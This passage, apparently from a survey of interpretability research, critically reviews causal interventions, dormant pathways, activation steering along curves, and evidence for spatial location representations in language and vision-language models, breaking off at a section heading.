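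Even moderate interventions can produce states that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the states inputs produce all lie within a circle of radius 1, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. An intervention that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

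Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states altered by three common methods, one of which adds mean differences, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding IDs. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states usually are from one another. Grant and colleagues also cite published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

Such a departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It is "pernicious", in their term, if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. An abnormal pathway may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to control the model's output, but it cannot show how the model normally locates a cup.

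### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output always equals $x$. Only the third value passes $x$ to the output. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

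Now we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two entries. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the third value is still 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first entry and added half of it to the dormant second entry.

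Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They used sentences that name two people, repeat one name and stop where the other belongs, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", and it does this by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. They ran DAS inside an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little, and again on the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the average reduction in the score gap between the correct and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher, which is the goal of the patch.

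| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the next computation ignores, and patching the whole activation had no such effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Everything the model computes at a token passes through its residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. This favors location IDs, which researchers estimate from residual-stream states, although the model can still carry a cup's position through other tokens.

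Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as reflecting how information is spread over many units. They point out that even the small network's supposedly faithful third entry has a disconnected part. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

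We get that number only if we leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect a single output. We therefore can't settle the argument with this small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call its division into faithful and dormant directions artificial, since rotating the hidden values swaps their roles. They consider the division meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

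The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP direction reduced the score gap by 46.7% but changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything, noting that a fall in a word's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so three effects of this size could change the choice. Reporting both the reduction in the score gap and the share of changed choices avoids the problem.

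Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair. But they agree with Makelov and colleagues on the most useful result. When they repeated the name experiment, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, while one in the MLP changed it in 4%.

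In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through the wrong pathway. They added hidden units to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These units are inactive on every normal test sentence and activate only when an intervention pushes later states outside their natural range. Switching them off shows which successes depended on them. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on a pronoun task with the more visible kinds of hidden unit present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mostly on those units.

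Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones did not separate wrong-pathway successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task, wrong-pathway successes were farther from the nearest natural state than genuine successes in fewer than half of comparisons, which is worse than chance. A test that limits later units to their natural ranges and checks whether the effect survives did much better, except when each hidden contribution stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

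In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added units, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such activity, but only when the search had to avoid the direction the model uses. Training a direction to change the answer rewards any pathway that works, including a dormant one. A location ID comes from an average and isn't selected for its effect, so it is less likely to work through a dormant pathway at a natural dose.

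### Redundancy

Ablation can also miss a direction that the model uses. If the state of "cup" contains its position twice, in the second entry and in the fifth, removing one copy may not change the output. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which are inactive in normal runs and take over when another component stops working. In that case, the model normally uses the direction, but the ablation changes the computation it was meant to test.

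In their GPT-2 experiments, Wu and colleagues could not change the answer by patching any single attention head in the layer that identifies the repeated name, but patching the combined output of that layer's heads changed it in 48% of cases. No single head carried the information, so a researcher who tested the heads one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered.

To guard against this, we can ablate the direction at several tokens and layers at once, or remove a whole subspace, as researchers did with the word grids discussed later. Larger ablations disrupt more of the model's other computations, so we need to compare them with ablations of a control subspace of the same size. If pushing activations along the direction changes the output but ablating it doesn't, that suggests redundancy, but the push may instead have activated a pathway that is normally dormant.

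### Steering along a curve

If location IDs lie on a curve, like the half circle described earlier, moving an activation in a straight line takes it off the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following such a curve makes a difference. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers drew a smooth curve through these averages and did the same for months, letters and ages.

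In one experiment, the model's state was replaced with 50 successive points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When the path was a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

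Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each path deviated from it. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for states that would produce a sequence of natural outputs and checking how closely those states followed the original curve, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Task | Departure from natural outputs, curve | Departure, straight line | Fit to the curve, states found in reverse | Fit, straight line |
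|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The method also worked on a surface. After Llama processed a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, moving the state along one axis of the fitted surface changed the row but not the column. A spatial direction should be selective in this way.

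Another experiment used a small video model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. Here the "behavior" is a set of probabilities computed from the distances between the encoder's state and the average state for each position. These probabilities closely match the geometry of the states (a correlation of 0.99), but partly because they are computed from those states, much like a probe's reading. The model's predicted pictures are better evidence. Moving the state along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while moving it along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars.

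Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that geometry is "not merely incidental" and is the proper object for controlling a model. Their experiments show that straight lines can lead through states the model handles badly, but they give less support to the wider claim. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to give those answers along the way. Comparing the curve with straight segments joining the same averages would show how much the smooth curve adds.

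The reverse test is stronger because it starts from the outputs, but its fit for ages was only 0.47. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model. In each task the concept is the answer, whereas a cup's position is an intermediate result that the model must compare with the lamp's. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not yet tested such intermediate quantities.

### Geometry that random directions share

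Some geometric findings need a control before anyone tests whether the model uses them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported two patterns in the Gemma model. The vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, and the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish formed the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. The paper checked the result on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

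Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of concepts would give the same patterns. They found both patterns again when they repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated objects, and then with random word vectors from an untrained model. Even "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

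Part of the explanation is a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors spread equally in every direction. This makes most of them nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose three words have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an invented category containing them has their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as its vector. The difference between the first word's vector and the category vector is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Its dot product with the category vector is zero, so the two are perpendicular regardless of what the words mean.

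Some of the original evidence is less vulnerable to this criticism. In their 2025 conference talk on the same paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues compared the similarities between concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy and with the similarities between shuffled vectors. High dimensionality alone would not explain a match with the hierarchy that disappears after shuffling.

For spatial maps, the criticism applies most directly to claims that the horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so perpendicular axes are weak evidence of a spatial layout. The order of the places is much stronger evidence, because random location vectors would all be about equally far apart, whereas in a grid neighbors are close and opposite corners are far apart.

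## Object locations in vision-language models: the spatial ID experiments

Flipping a photograph of a dog to the left of a cat changes the correct answer to "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" but not the question, so any difference between a model's two answers must come from the image. Kang and colleagues used such pairs to find which tokens carry an object's position at each layer. They then estimated location IDs at those tokens and added them to the states of objects in real photographs to see whether the answers changed. They tested 11 VLMs of up to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, LLaMA, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families.

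### Mirror swapping

The first experiment is activation patching with the flipped photograph as the second run. The photographs come from COCO-Spatial, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for the spatial relations between objects. At one layer at a time, Kang and colleagues replaced the states of all image tokens, all text tokens, or only the words for the two objects with the states from the flipped photograph. They measured the effect as

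$$\text{shift} = \frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{flipped}}}$$

where $L$ is the log probability of the word that is correct for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a shift of 1 means that the model answered as it does for the flipped photograph. If the log probability is −0.1 for the original, −3.1 for the flipped version and −2.5 after the patch, the shift is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

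Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers, which faded with depth. Replacing the text tokens had little effect at first and a strong one after the middle layers. Replacing the object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers, which Kang and colleagues call the "modality merging" layers in their conference slides. Attention has probably not yet copied the dog's position to the word "dog" before this band, and later tokens have probably already received the information they need after it. The object words are the most informative of the three sets. Replacing all the text tokens in a late layer would change the answer whatever route the information had taken, because they include the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

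As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the photograph's colors instead of flipping it. The shifts then ranged from about −20 to 20 with no clear pattern, which they describe as mostly noise. Much of that range comes from the formula. Changing the colors barely affects whether the dog is on the left, so the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any small difference. Color changes don't produce the clean switch that flipping does, but the raw change in log probability would have been a better measure of how small their effect is.

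A second control, which is easier to interpret, replaced the same number of randomly chosen non-object words and had only a small effect. Replacing the object words and their immediate neighbors had slightly more effect than replacing the object words alone, which is another sign that some position information spreads to nearby tokens.

Kang and colleagues also tried pairs of images in which two objects stay in place but exchange colors. Replacing the state of the word "backpack" did not change the answer, but replacing the states of the color words in the middle layers did. They suggest that the state of a color word contains the location of that color, and that the model matches this with the location of the object. However, the result would be the same if the state of "red" contained the identity of the red object instead.

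### Extracting the spatial IDs

To balance objects and places, Kang and colleagues built their own scenes by pasting pairs of computer-rendered objects onto random natural backgrounds. They used 55 objects, combined into 90 pairs, in four sizes. On a 4-by-4 grid, the first object can go in any of 16 cells and the second in any of the remaining 15, which gives 240 arrangements and 90 × 4 × 240 = 86,400 images. The two-step average then gives one ID for each cell.

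To find the horizontal axis, they took every pair of cells in the same row, subtracted the ID of the left cell from that of the right cell, and averaged the differences:

$$h = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{\text{rows } r}\ \sum_{a > b}\left[\hat v(r,a) - \hat v(r,b)\right]$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are column numbers, and 24 is the number of pairs (six in each of four rows). After we collect terms, the IDs in the four columns have weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the sum. These are also the weights for fitting a straight line to four evenly spaced points, so the horizontal axis is the direction of the best linear trend from left to right. The vertical axis comes from the columns in the same way.

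The IDs of many models form an approximate 4-by-4 grid when plotted on these two axes. Random vectors would also form a nearly perfect grid, so the plot is not strong evidence of spatial geometry. Sixteen random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the projection of each one onto $h$ depends almost entirely on its own weight in the sum. The four columns would therefore land near −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the four rows would land near the same values on the other axis.

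The share of variance along the axes separates the two cases. For 16 random vectors, two such axes would account for 2/15 of the variance, or about 13%. In the checks described earlier, with fewer objects and different object sizes, the axes accounted for at least half. The words "left" and "right" provide another check because they weren't used to construct the axes. Their states fell nearer the leftmost and rightmost IDs, respectively.

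### Steering answers about photographs

To test whether the models use the IDs, Kang and colleagues used 100 photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another. They added the ID of one cell to the state of an object word and subtracted the ID of the mirror-image cell in the same row. The log probability of "right" rose when the added ID came from the right side of the grid and fell when it came from the left, whichever answer the model had originally given. The effect was largest in the middle layers, as expected from the mirror swaps.

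The most convincing results come from questions that do not mention left or right. Moving the first object to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely when the other object was on the left, and had the opposite effect when the other object was on the right. The effect depends on where the second object is, so the vector could not merely be favoring particular words. Moving an object into the space between two others also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it was between them.

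Kang and colleagues then tried to reverse the answers of all 11 models on COCO-Spatial. They counted an answer as reversed if the more likely of the two options, such as "left" and "right", changed. In the median model, the IDs reversed about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the state they added it to. They write that subtracting the opposite ID roughly preserves the state's length, but this would be true only if the two IDs were nearly equal. In a flat square grid, the vertical parts of the two IDs cancel and the horizontal parts add up, leaving a push of between 3.2 and 9.5 times the length of the original state, depending on the cell. Two states of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, so the push is larger than any natural difference between two "dog" states of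 about equal length.

If an intervention destroyed all information about the two positions, the preferred option would change in about half of cases by chance. Random vectors changed it in 29.5% of cases, as one would expect if they destroyed that information on about three-fifths of the questions. The median reversal rate for the spatial IDs was 64%, which is too high for disruption alone to explain. But the IDs reversed only 46% of answers in the LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and 48% in the one with 13 billion, which disruption could explain. For those two models, the graded changes in log probability are better evidence than the reversals.

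The choice of layers also favors the IDs somewhat, because Kang and colleagues used the three layers where the IDs had the greatest effect and took the noise results from the same layers. A test at the natural strength, with layers chosen on separate photographs and a control such as IDs computed from shuffled location labels, would give better evidence of how the models normally locate the dog.

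Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, repeated the steering in ten VLMs with a different kind of answer. They asked which quarter of the picture contained an object and labeled the four options A to D, so the answer was a letter rather than a spatial word. They averaged the states of the object word for each quarter and added five times the difference between two of these averages. In the most responsive layers, this moved answers to the intended quarter about 8 to 33 percentage points more often than a random vector of the same length did. Pushing along the wrong axis or at an unrelated token changed the rate by about 3 points at most.

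These effects are smaller than those Kang and colleagues found, though the two measures differ. The effects were close to zero in the first eight or so layers and appeared only in the middle and later ones. When Wang and Xu asked the models to think step by step, the effect disappeared in eight of the ten, partly because they read the scores of the four letters at the point where the model would begin its reasoning. When they let three models reason and steered again just before the model produced its letter, the score of the intended letter rose. Janus-Pro-7B showed the largest effect on the scores, but steering did not change the accuracy of the answers it wrote out.

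### Other words, other directions

Kang and colleagues compared IDs from the object words with IDs from "left" and "right" in four models, including the Qwen model mentioned earlier. They applied each set of IDs to both kinds of word. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Object IDs on object words | Object IDs on "left" and "right" | "Left"/"right" IDs on object words | "Left"/"right" IDs on "left" and "right" |
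|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

Adding IDs derived from the object words to those same words works best in every model, but by a much smaller margin in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, where several of the other rates are close to the median for noise. In the Qwen models, IDs from the object words changed nearly half the answers even when added to "left" and "right". Either those two words also contribute to the comparison, or vectors this long affect any token that attends to them.

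Horizontal steering should not affect answers about vertical position. In LLaVA, changing an ID's column had no effect on "above" and "below", and changing its row had no effect on "left" and "right". In some other models the two axes were strongly correlated, so steering to the right would also steer partly up or down. Such a correlation is unlikely to arise by chance, although a right angle between the axes could.

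LLaVA confuses height with depth. IDs that made "above" more likely also changed the probabilities of "in front" and "behind", and the states of the height and depth words fell at nearly the same points on the grid. Kang and colleagues are inconsistent about which words go together, pairing "above" with "front" in the steering results and in one description of the word states, but with "behind" in another. In photographs taken from eye level, objects further away on the ground appear higher in the picture, so pairing "above" with "behind" would be a reasonable shortcut. Either way, a model with only a flat grid has no separate direction for depth.

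### Wrong IDs and wrong answers

If the models use these vectors, wrong answers should often occur alongside wrong positions. Kang and colleagues projected the states of the two object words onto the horizontal axis and compared the gap between the projections with the true gap in the photograph. In LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaMA 3.2 11B, the error in the projected gap tended to be larger when the answer was wrong. They conclude that the later stages of these models mostly follow the positions they receive, and that the errors arise earlier.

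To find out where the models' errors arose, Kang and colleagues blurred either the object in question or one of four other regions. On the questions that LLaVA got wrong, its answers were relatively more sensitive to blurring the other regions, which suggests that its vision encoder had failed to find the object. LLaMA showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the transfer from image to text. They call these conclusions preliminary.

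They then added the correct IDs to the object words and measured accuracy on synthetic scenes. In LLaVA, this raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points at the first layer and had little effect in intermediate and later layers. In LLaMA, which was already more accurate, the gain was about 1 point, in the middle layers. The LLaVA result shows that the rest of the network can use a correct position when given one. It is weaker evidence that the vision encoder caused the errors, since the added ID would also make up for a failure to transfer the position to the text.

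More accurate models were also easier to steer, which led Kang and colleagues to train a model to form better IDs. They fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on synthetic scenes, changing only some weights in the last six blocks of its vision encoder. One version used the usual training objective. The other was also trained to make its IDs at layer 11 point in the same direction as the correct ones. Both began with 77% accuracy on COCO-Spatial and reached 84% after 1,600 steps. After 3,200 steps, the version with the extra objective reached 91% and the other 85%.

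By 1,600 steps, the usual training loss had fallen below 0.01 in both versions, so the ordinary version had almost nothing left to learn from the synthetic scenes, while the ID objective still provided a training signal. Training the same layer to predict plain coordinates would show whether the improvement depends on the IDs or would come from any extra supervision about position.

### How position could reach the words

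Kang and colleagues offer a simple account of why location IDs appear in so many models. It starts from the codes that vision encoders use to keep track of where each patch of the image belongs. They write the vector of a patch at place $p$ as

$$x_p = s + P\,\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p$$

where $s$ is the content of the patch, $\psi(p)$ is its position code, $P$ is a matrix that maps the code into the space of token states, and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small remainder. They then assume that when the word "dog" attends to the image, nearly all the weight goes to the patch that shows the dog. The attention head therefore adds $W_O W_V x_p$ to the state of "dog". When we average over all places and subtract, the content cancels because it is the same dog everywhere:

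$$\hat v(p) \approx W_O W_V P\,[\psi(p) - \bar\psi]$$

In this account, the location ID is the position code after a fixed linear transformation, so if the codes form a grid, the IDs do too. The model can then copy the vision encoder's spatial layout instead of learning a separate one for words.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, because a dog covers many patches and real attention is spread out. The main support for the assumptions is the fit mentioned earlier, in which three dimensions of the position codes explained 85% to 90% of the variance in the IDs. Three dimensions would explain at most about a fifth of the variance of 16 unrelated vectors, so the fit is much better than chance. But the fit also raises doubts about the bowl shape suggested by their reading of the third dimension. Their calculation, as written, does not first subtract the average position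 code. One of the three dimensions may therefore represent that average, which can explain nothing about IDs that average to zero. The other two would be enough to represent the rows and columns of a flat grid.

Video models are a partial counterexample. Kang and colleagues repeated the averaging with synthetic eight-frame videos, using the time an object appears instead of its location. The resulting temporal IDs separated earlier frames from later ones, and adding the ID of a later frame made the answer "after" more likely. Two of the three models they examined receive frame times as ordinary text rather than as a numerical code, so temporal IDs can arise without the mechanism in the formula.

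In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the position codes more directly. They left every pixel of a photograph in place but gave each patch the column code of its mirror-image position. If left and right come from these codes, the model should answer as it does for the flipped photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B did so on 84% to 93% of questions, compared with 6% to 20% with normal codes. The same change altered only 3% to 8% of the answers about above and below that the models had gotten right for both the original photograph and a flipped copy. Mirroring the position numbers that the language model itself assigns to the image tokens changed at most about 3% of the left-right answers.

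Some of the changes came from disruption, since any damage to the codes can reverse an answer when there are only two options. Random rearrangements of the columns also reversed many answers, but they reversed 19 to 31 percentage points more when they changed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it. On photographs with four possible answers, mirroring the codes turned 72% to 95% of answers into the opposite relation in the four models tested. Cui, Yang and colleagues did not extract location IDs, so they tested the formula's premise, not the formula itself. One could estimate the IDs with mirrored codes and check whether the left and right columns change places.

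### Ordering information in the background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues find that spatial information comes mainly from the image tokens, including those that show no object, rather than from the object words discussed so far. Most of their images contain three colored squares, shapes or objects in a row or column. A typical prompt for the model to complete is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

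In the spatial ID experiments, probes were trained to predict from a square's tokens whether the square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. They were almost perfectly accurate on new images. When applied to the empty background, they labeled the tokens in vertical strips, so the tokens above and below the left square were also labeled "left".

This is partly expected, because all patches in a column share part of their position code. In Gemma-3-4B, whose encoder adds a position vector to each patch at the start, the strips were present before any attention. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which brings in position through attention, they took five to ten layers to form. A strip could therefore reflect only the patch's place in the image, rather than the order of the squares. To separate the two, Cui, Prakash and colleagues shifted the row so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one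 layout and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts could still tell the two cases apart, so the states contain some information about order. But a probe trained on one layout usually failed on the other, so the states also contain absolute position.

The causal test changes only the positional information in the image tokens and keeps the colors the same. It replaces the tokens for the left square with those for a square of the same color on the right side of a second image, and vice versa. If the model uses the positional information, it should then name the color of the wrong square. Replacing only the tokens of the two squares did not reliably have this effect, but replacing the tokens of the surrounding strips as well did. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this larger replacement worked on the image vectors before the first layer of the language model and on the states up to about layer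 24 of 28.

The two exchanges differ greatly in size, though. The model's image grid has 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers four of them, and each strip is four columns wide. Exchanging the two squares replaces eight tokens, while exchanging two full-height strips replaces 96 of the 144, which is close to giving the model the other image. The comparison does show that the squares' own tokens are not enough. Exchanging the background while leaving the squares alone would show how much the background contributes by itself.

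Cui, Prakash and colleagues then removed the location information that comes from the vision encoder. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a lone square of the same color in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty background. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B. This was still above the 33% expected from guessing, because the language model had partly rebuilt the order of the squares from what remained, which they call a backup mechanism. After this replacement, exchanging only the tokens of the squares did change the answer in layers 11 to 20 of the Qwen model. A fifth model, Pixtral-12B, seems to depend on the backup mechanism all the time, which may be why it answered only 55% to 63% of the synthetic questions correctly with the images intact.

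Adding the probe directions to every image token also corrected some errors on real photographs. With the best strength for each question, this corrected 40% of the failures in Gemma-3-4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures are upper limits because the strength was chosen after seeing the result. With one fixed strength, and counting the correct answers that became wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 71% in the Qwen model but only from 52.7% to 53.6% in Gemma. It is also unclear why the method works, because as described it adds the same vector to every image token, which leaves the differences between tokens on the left and those on the right unchanged.

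### Two routes to the answer

In both accounts, the information starts in the image tokens, since replacing them in the early layers changed the answer in the mirror swaps too. The accounts differ on the later layers, as the image tokens lost their influence around the middle layers in the mirror swaps, but the strips in Qwen2-VL-7B still mattered close to the end.

The wording of the questions could explain this. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so attention can copy each object's position to the corresponding word. "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" names only the green square, so no word in the question can hold the other square's position until the model has found that square. The model then still has to get the color from the image.

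Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the task determines how image information reaches the last token. The last token can read the image tokens directly, or the information can pass through the words of the question. Each test uses two images that require different answers to the same question. The model receives one image, but at every layer the experimenters replace the states of all text tokens except the last with those from a run on the other image. The answer shows whether the model follows the image tokens or the text states. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that followed the text states.

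| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two objects | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Location of one object in the picture | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Recognizing an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |

For questions about relations, which Kang and colleagues used, the position passes through the question, while for recognition the model takes information directly from the image. Salazar and colleagues regard the colored-square task as a form of recognition and attribute the disagreement to the difference in tasks. This fits the evidence well, although they did not run the colored-square task itself, which also requires finding the right square. The task is not the only factor, because questions about one object's location (their middle row) switched routes between simple drawings and photographs, and adding a list of possible answers to the prompt shifted recognition toward the text route.

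The models can route information differently when a researcher blocks one path. Preventing the last token from attending to the image hardly affected accuracy, even for recognition, which normally depends on that connection. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise but kept the text states from the run with the real image, the model still answered at least 82% of the questions correctly. The backup that appeared when Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the order from the image tokens may likewise be better evidence of what a model can do than of what it normally does.

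The same caution applies to the object words. Blocking attention from the question's words to the image reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on relations by 35 percentage points for photographs but by only 10.5 for synthetic images, where the model had made no mistakes before the block. The model normally answers these questions by carrying the objects' positions into the question's words, but in simple scenes it can usually answer correctly without doing so.

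## Three-dimensional layouts: averaging across rendered scenes

To judge which of two cubes is nearer to a sphere, a model needs something like a floor plan, which stays the same when the camera moves, rather than a flat grid of picture positions. Wang and Gao looked for such a plan in two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They showed the models videos of simple rendered scenes, averaged the states of each kind of object over many random layouts, and removed those averages to see whether what remained reflected the layout. They conclude that the models contain a map of the scene that "causally controls" their spatial outputs. The averaging does reveal some of the layout, but they did not measure the models' outputs in the experiment behind the causal claim.

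### From a video to one state per object

Each scene contains three to eight cubes, spheres and cylinders on a flat 8-by-8-unit floor. A program chooses every object's shape, size, position and color at random, then renders 16 frames from a moving camera. By default, the camera follows an arc around the scene while its height, distance and aim drift. The main set has 1,000 scenes.

An object covers several patches in each frame. To combine their states, Wang and Gao use a mask that marks the object's pixels. If a fraction $c_p$ of patch $p$ shows the object, its state for that frame is

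$$h = \frac{\sum_p c_p h_p}{\sum_p c_p}$$

where the sums leave out patches that the object barely touches. For a cube that fills one patch with state (4, 0) and half of another with state (1, 0), this gives (3, 0). Averaging over the frames then gives one vector for each object in each scene.

If the camera travels halfway around the scene, a cube on the left of the first frame ends up on the right of the last one, so averaging over frames removes much of the difference between left and right.

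Eight colors and three shapes give 24 identities, such as "red cube". Wang and Gao average the states of each identity over all the scenes that contain it, then project out the 23 directions in which these averages differ. They do not then average different objects at the same place, as Kang and colleagues did for the cells of their grid. A red cube's remaining state in one scene therefore includes its position, but also its size, the influence of its neighbors and anything else that the 24 averages miss.

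### Before removing identity

At layer 17 of the Qwen model, a simple classifier recognized an object's shape every time and its color 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Position was much harder to read. For the coordinates, Wang and Gao report $R^2$, the share of the variance that a probe's predictions explain, which is zero for a probe that always guesses the average. It was −0.09 for the x coordinate, worse than guessing the average, and 0.28 for z. (A chart of the same results shows +0.09 for x, which would still be very poor.)

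Neither number is much evidence about position. The program that built the scene sets the x axis, and its direction can't be determined from the video alone unless the camera's path always bears the same relation to it. The scene descriptions define z as height and set it equal to the object's radius, because every object rests on the floor, so a probe that predicts z from these scenes is predicting size. Wang and Gao attribute the partial success to depth cues, which would make sense only if z meant distance from the camera.

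They also measured how much of the states' total squared length lies along the directions for each property. In Qwen, seven color directions held 11.86%, one shape direction held 0.88%, and three position directions held 0.085%. Color's share is about 140 times position's. But the position directions came from a probe that could hardly predict position, and three random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would hold about as much, 0.075% on average. The comparison confirms that color is prominent, but it does not measure how strongly the model represents position.

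### After removing identity

Distances between objects don't depend on the choice of axes, so they make a fairer test. For every pair of objects in a scene, Wang and Gao computed the cosine between their states and a closeness score that falls as the objects get further apart. They ranked the pairs by each number and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the pairs come in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 before the identity directions were removed. The table shows how it changed in the Qwen model as more of these directions were removed, and how well a probe could still read color.

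| Directions removed | Correlation with the true layout | Color accuracy (chance 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

This is the best evidence in the paper. The removed directions were calculated without using positions, so removing them cannot have fitted the states to the layout, as a probe might. The correlation also levels off just as color becomes unreadable, as one would expect if color had been hiding the layout.

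The spatial structure looks weaker when measured by the ratio of Dirichlet energy to its shuffled average, where 1 means no better than chance. In the two models and a third, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the ratio is lowest in the middle layers, but it stays between about 0.88 and 1 throughout. States that copied the floor plan exactly would have a ratio of roughly 0.4 for objects scattered like these. If everything else in the states were unrelated to the layout, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that the layout accounts for about a fifth of the squared distance between states.

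A correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a ratio near 0.9 because the correlation depends only on the order of the pairs. On the shelf with three places, the squared distances were 1, 1 and 4, and the energy ratio was 0.5. Suppose differences unrelated to position add 20 to each, making them 21, 21 and 24. The neighbors are still the closest pairs, so the correlation doesn't change, but the ratio rises to 42/44, or 0.95. So even after the removal, the layout is probably a small but fairly consistent part of the states.

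### The picture or the floor

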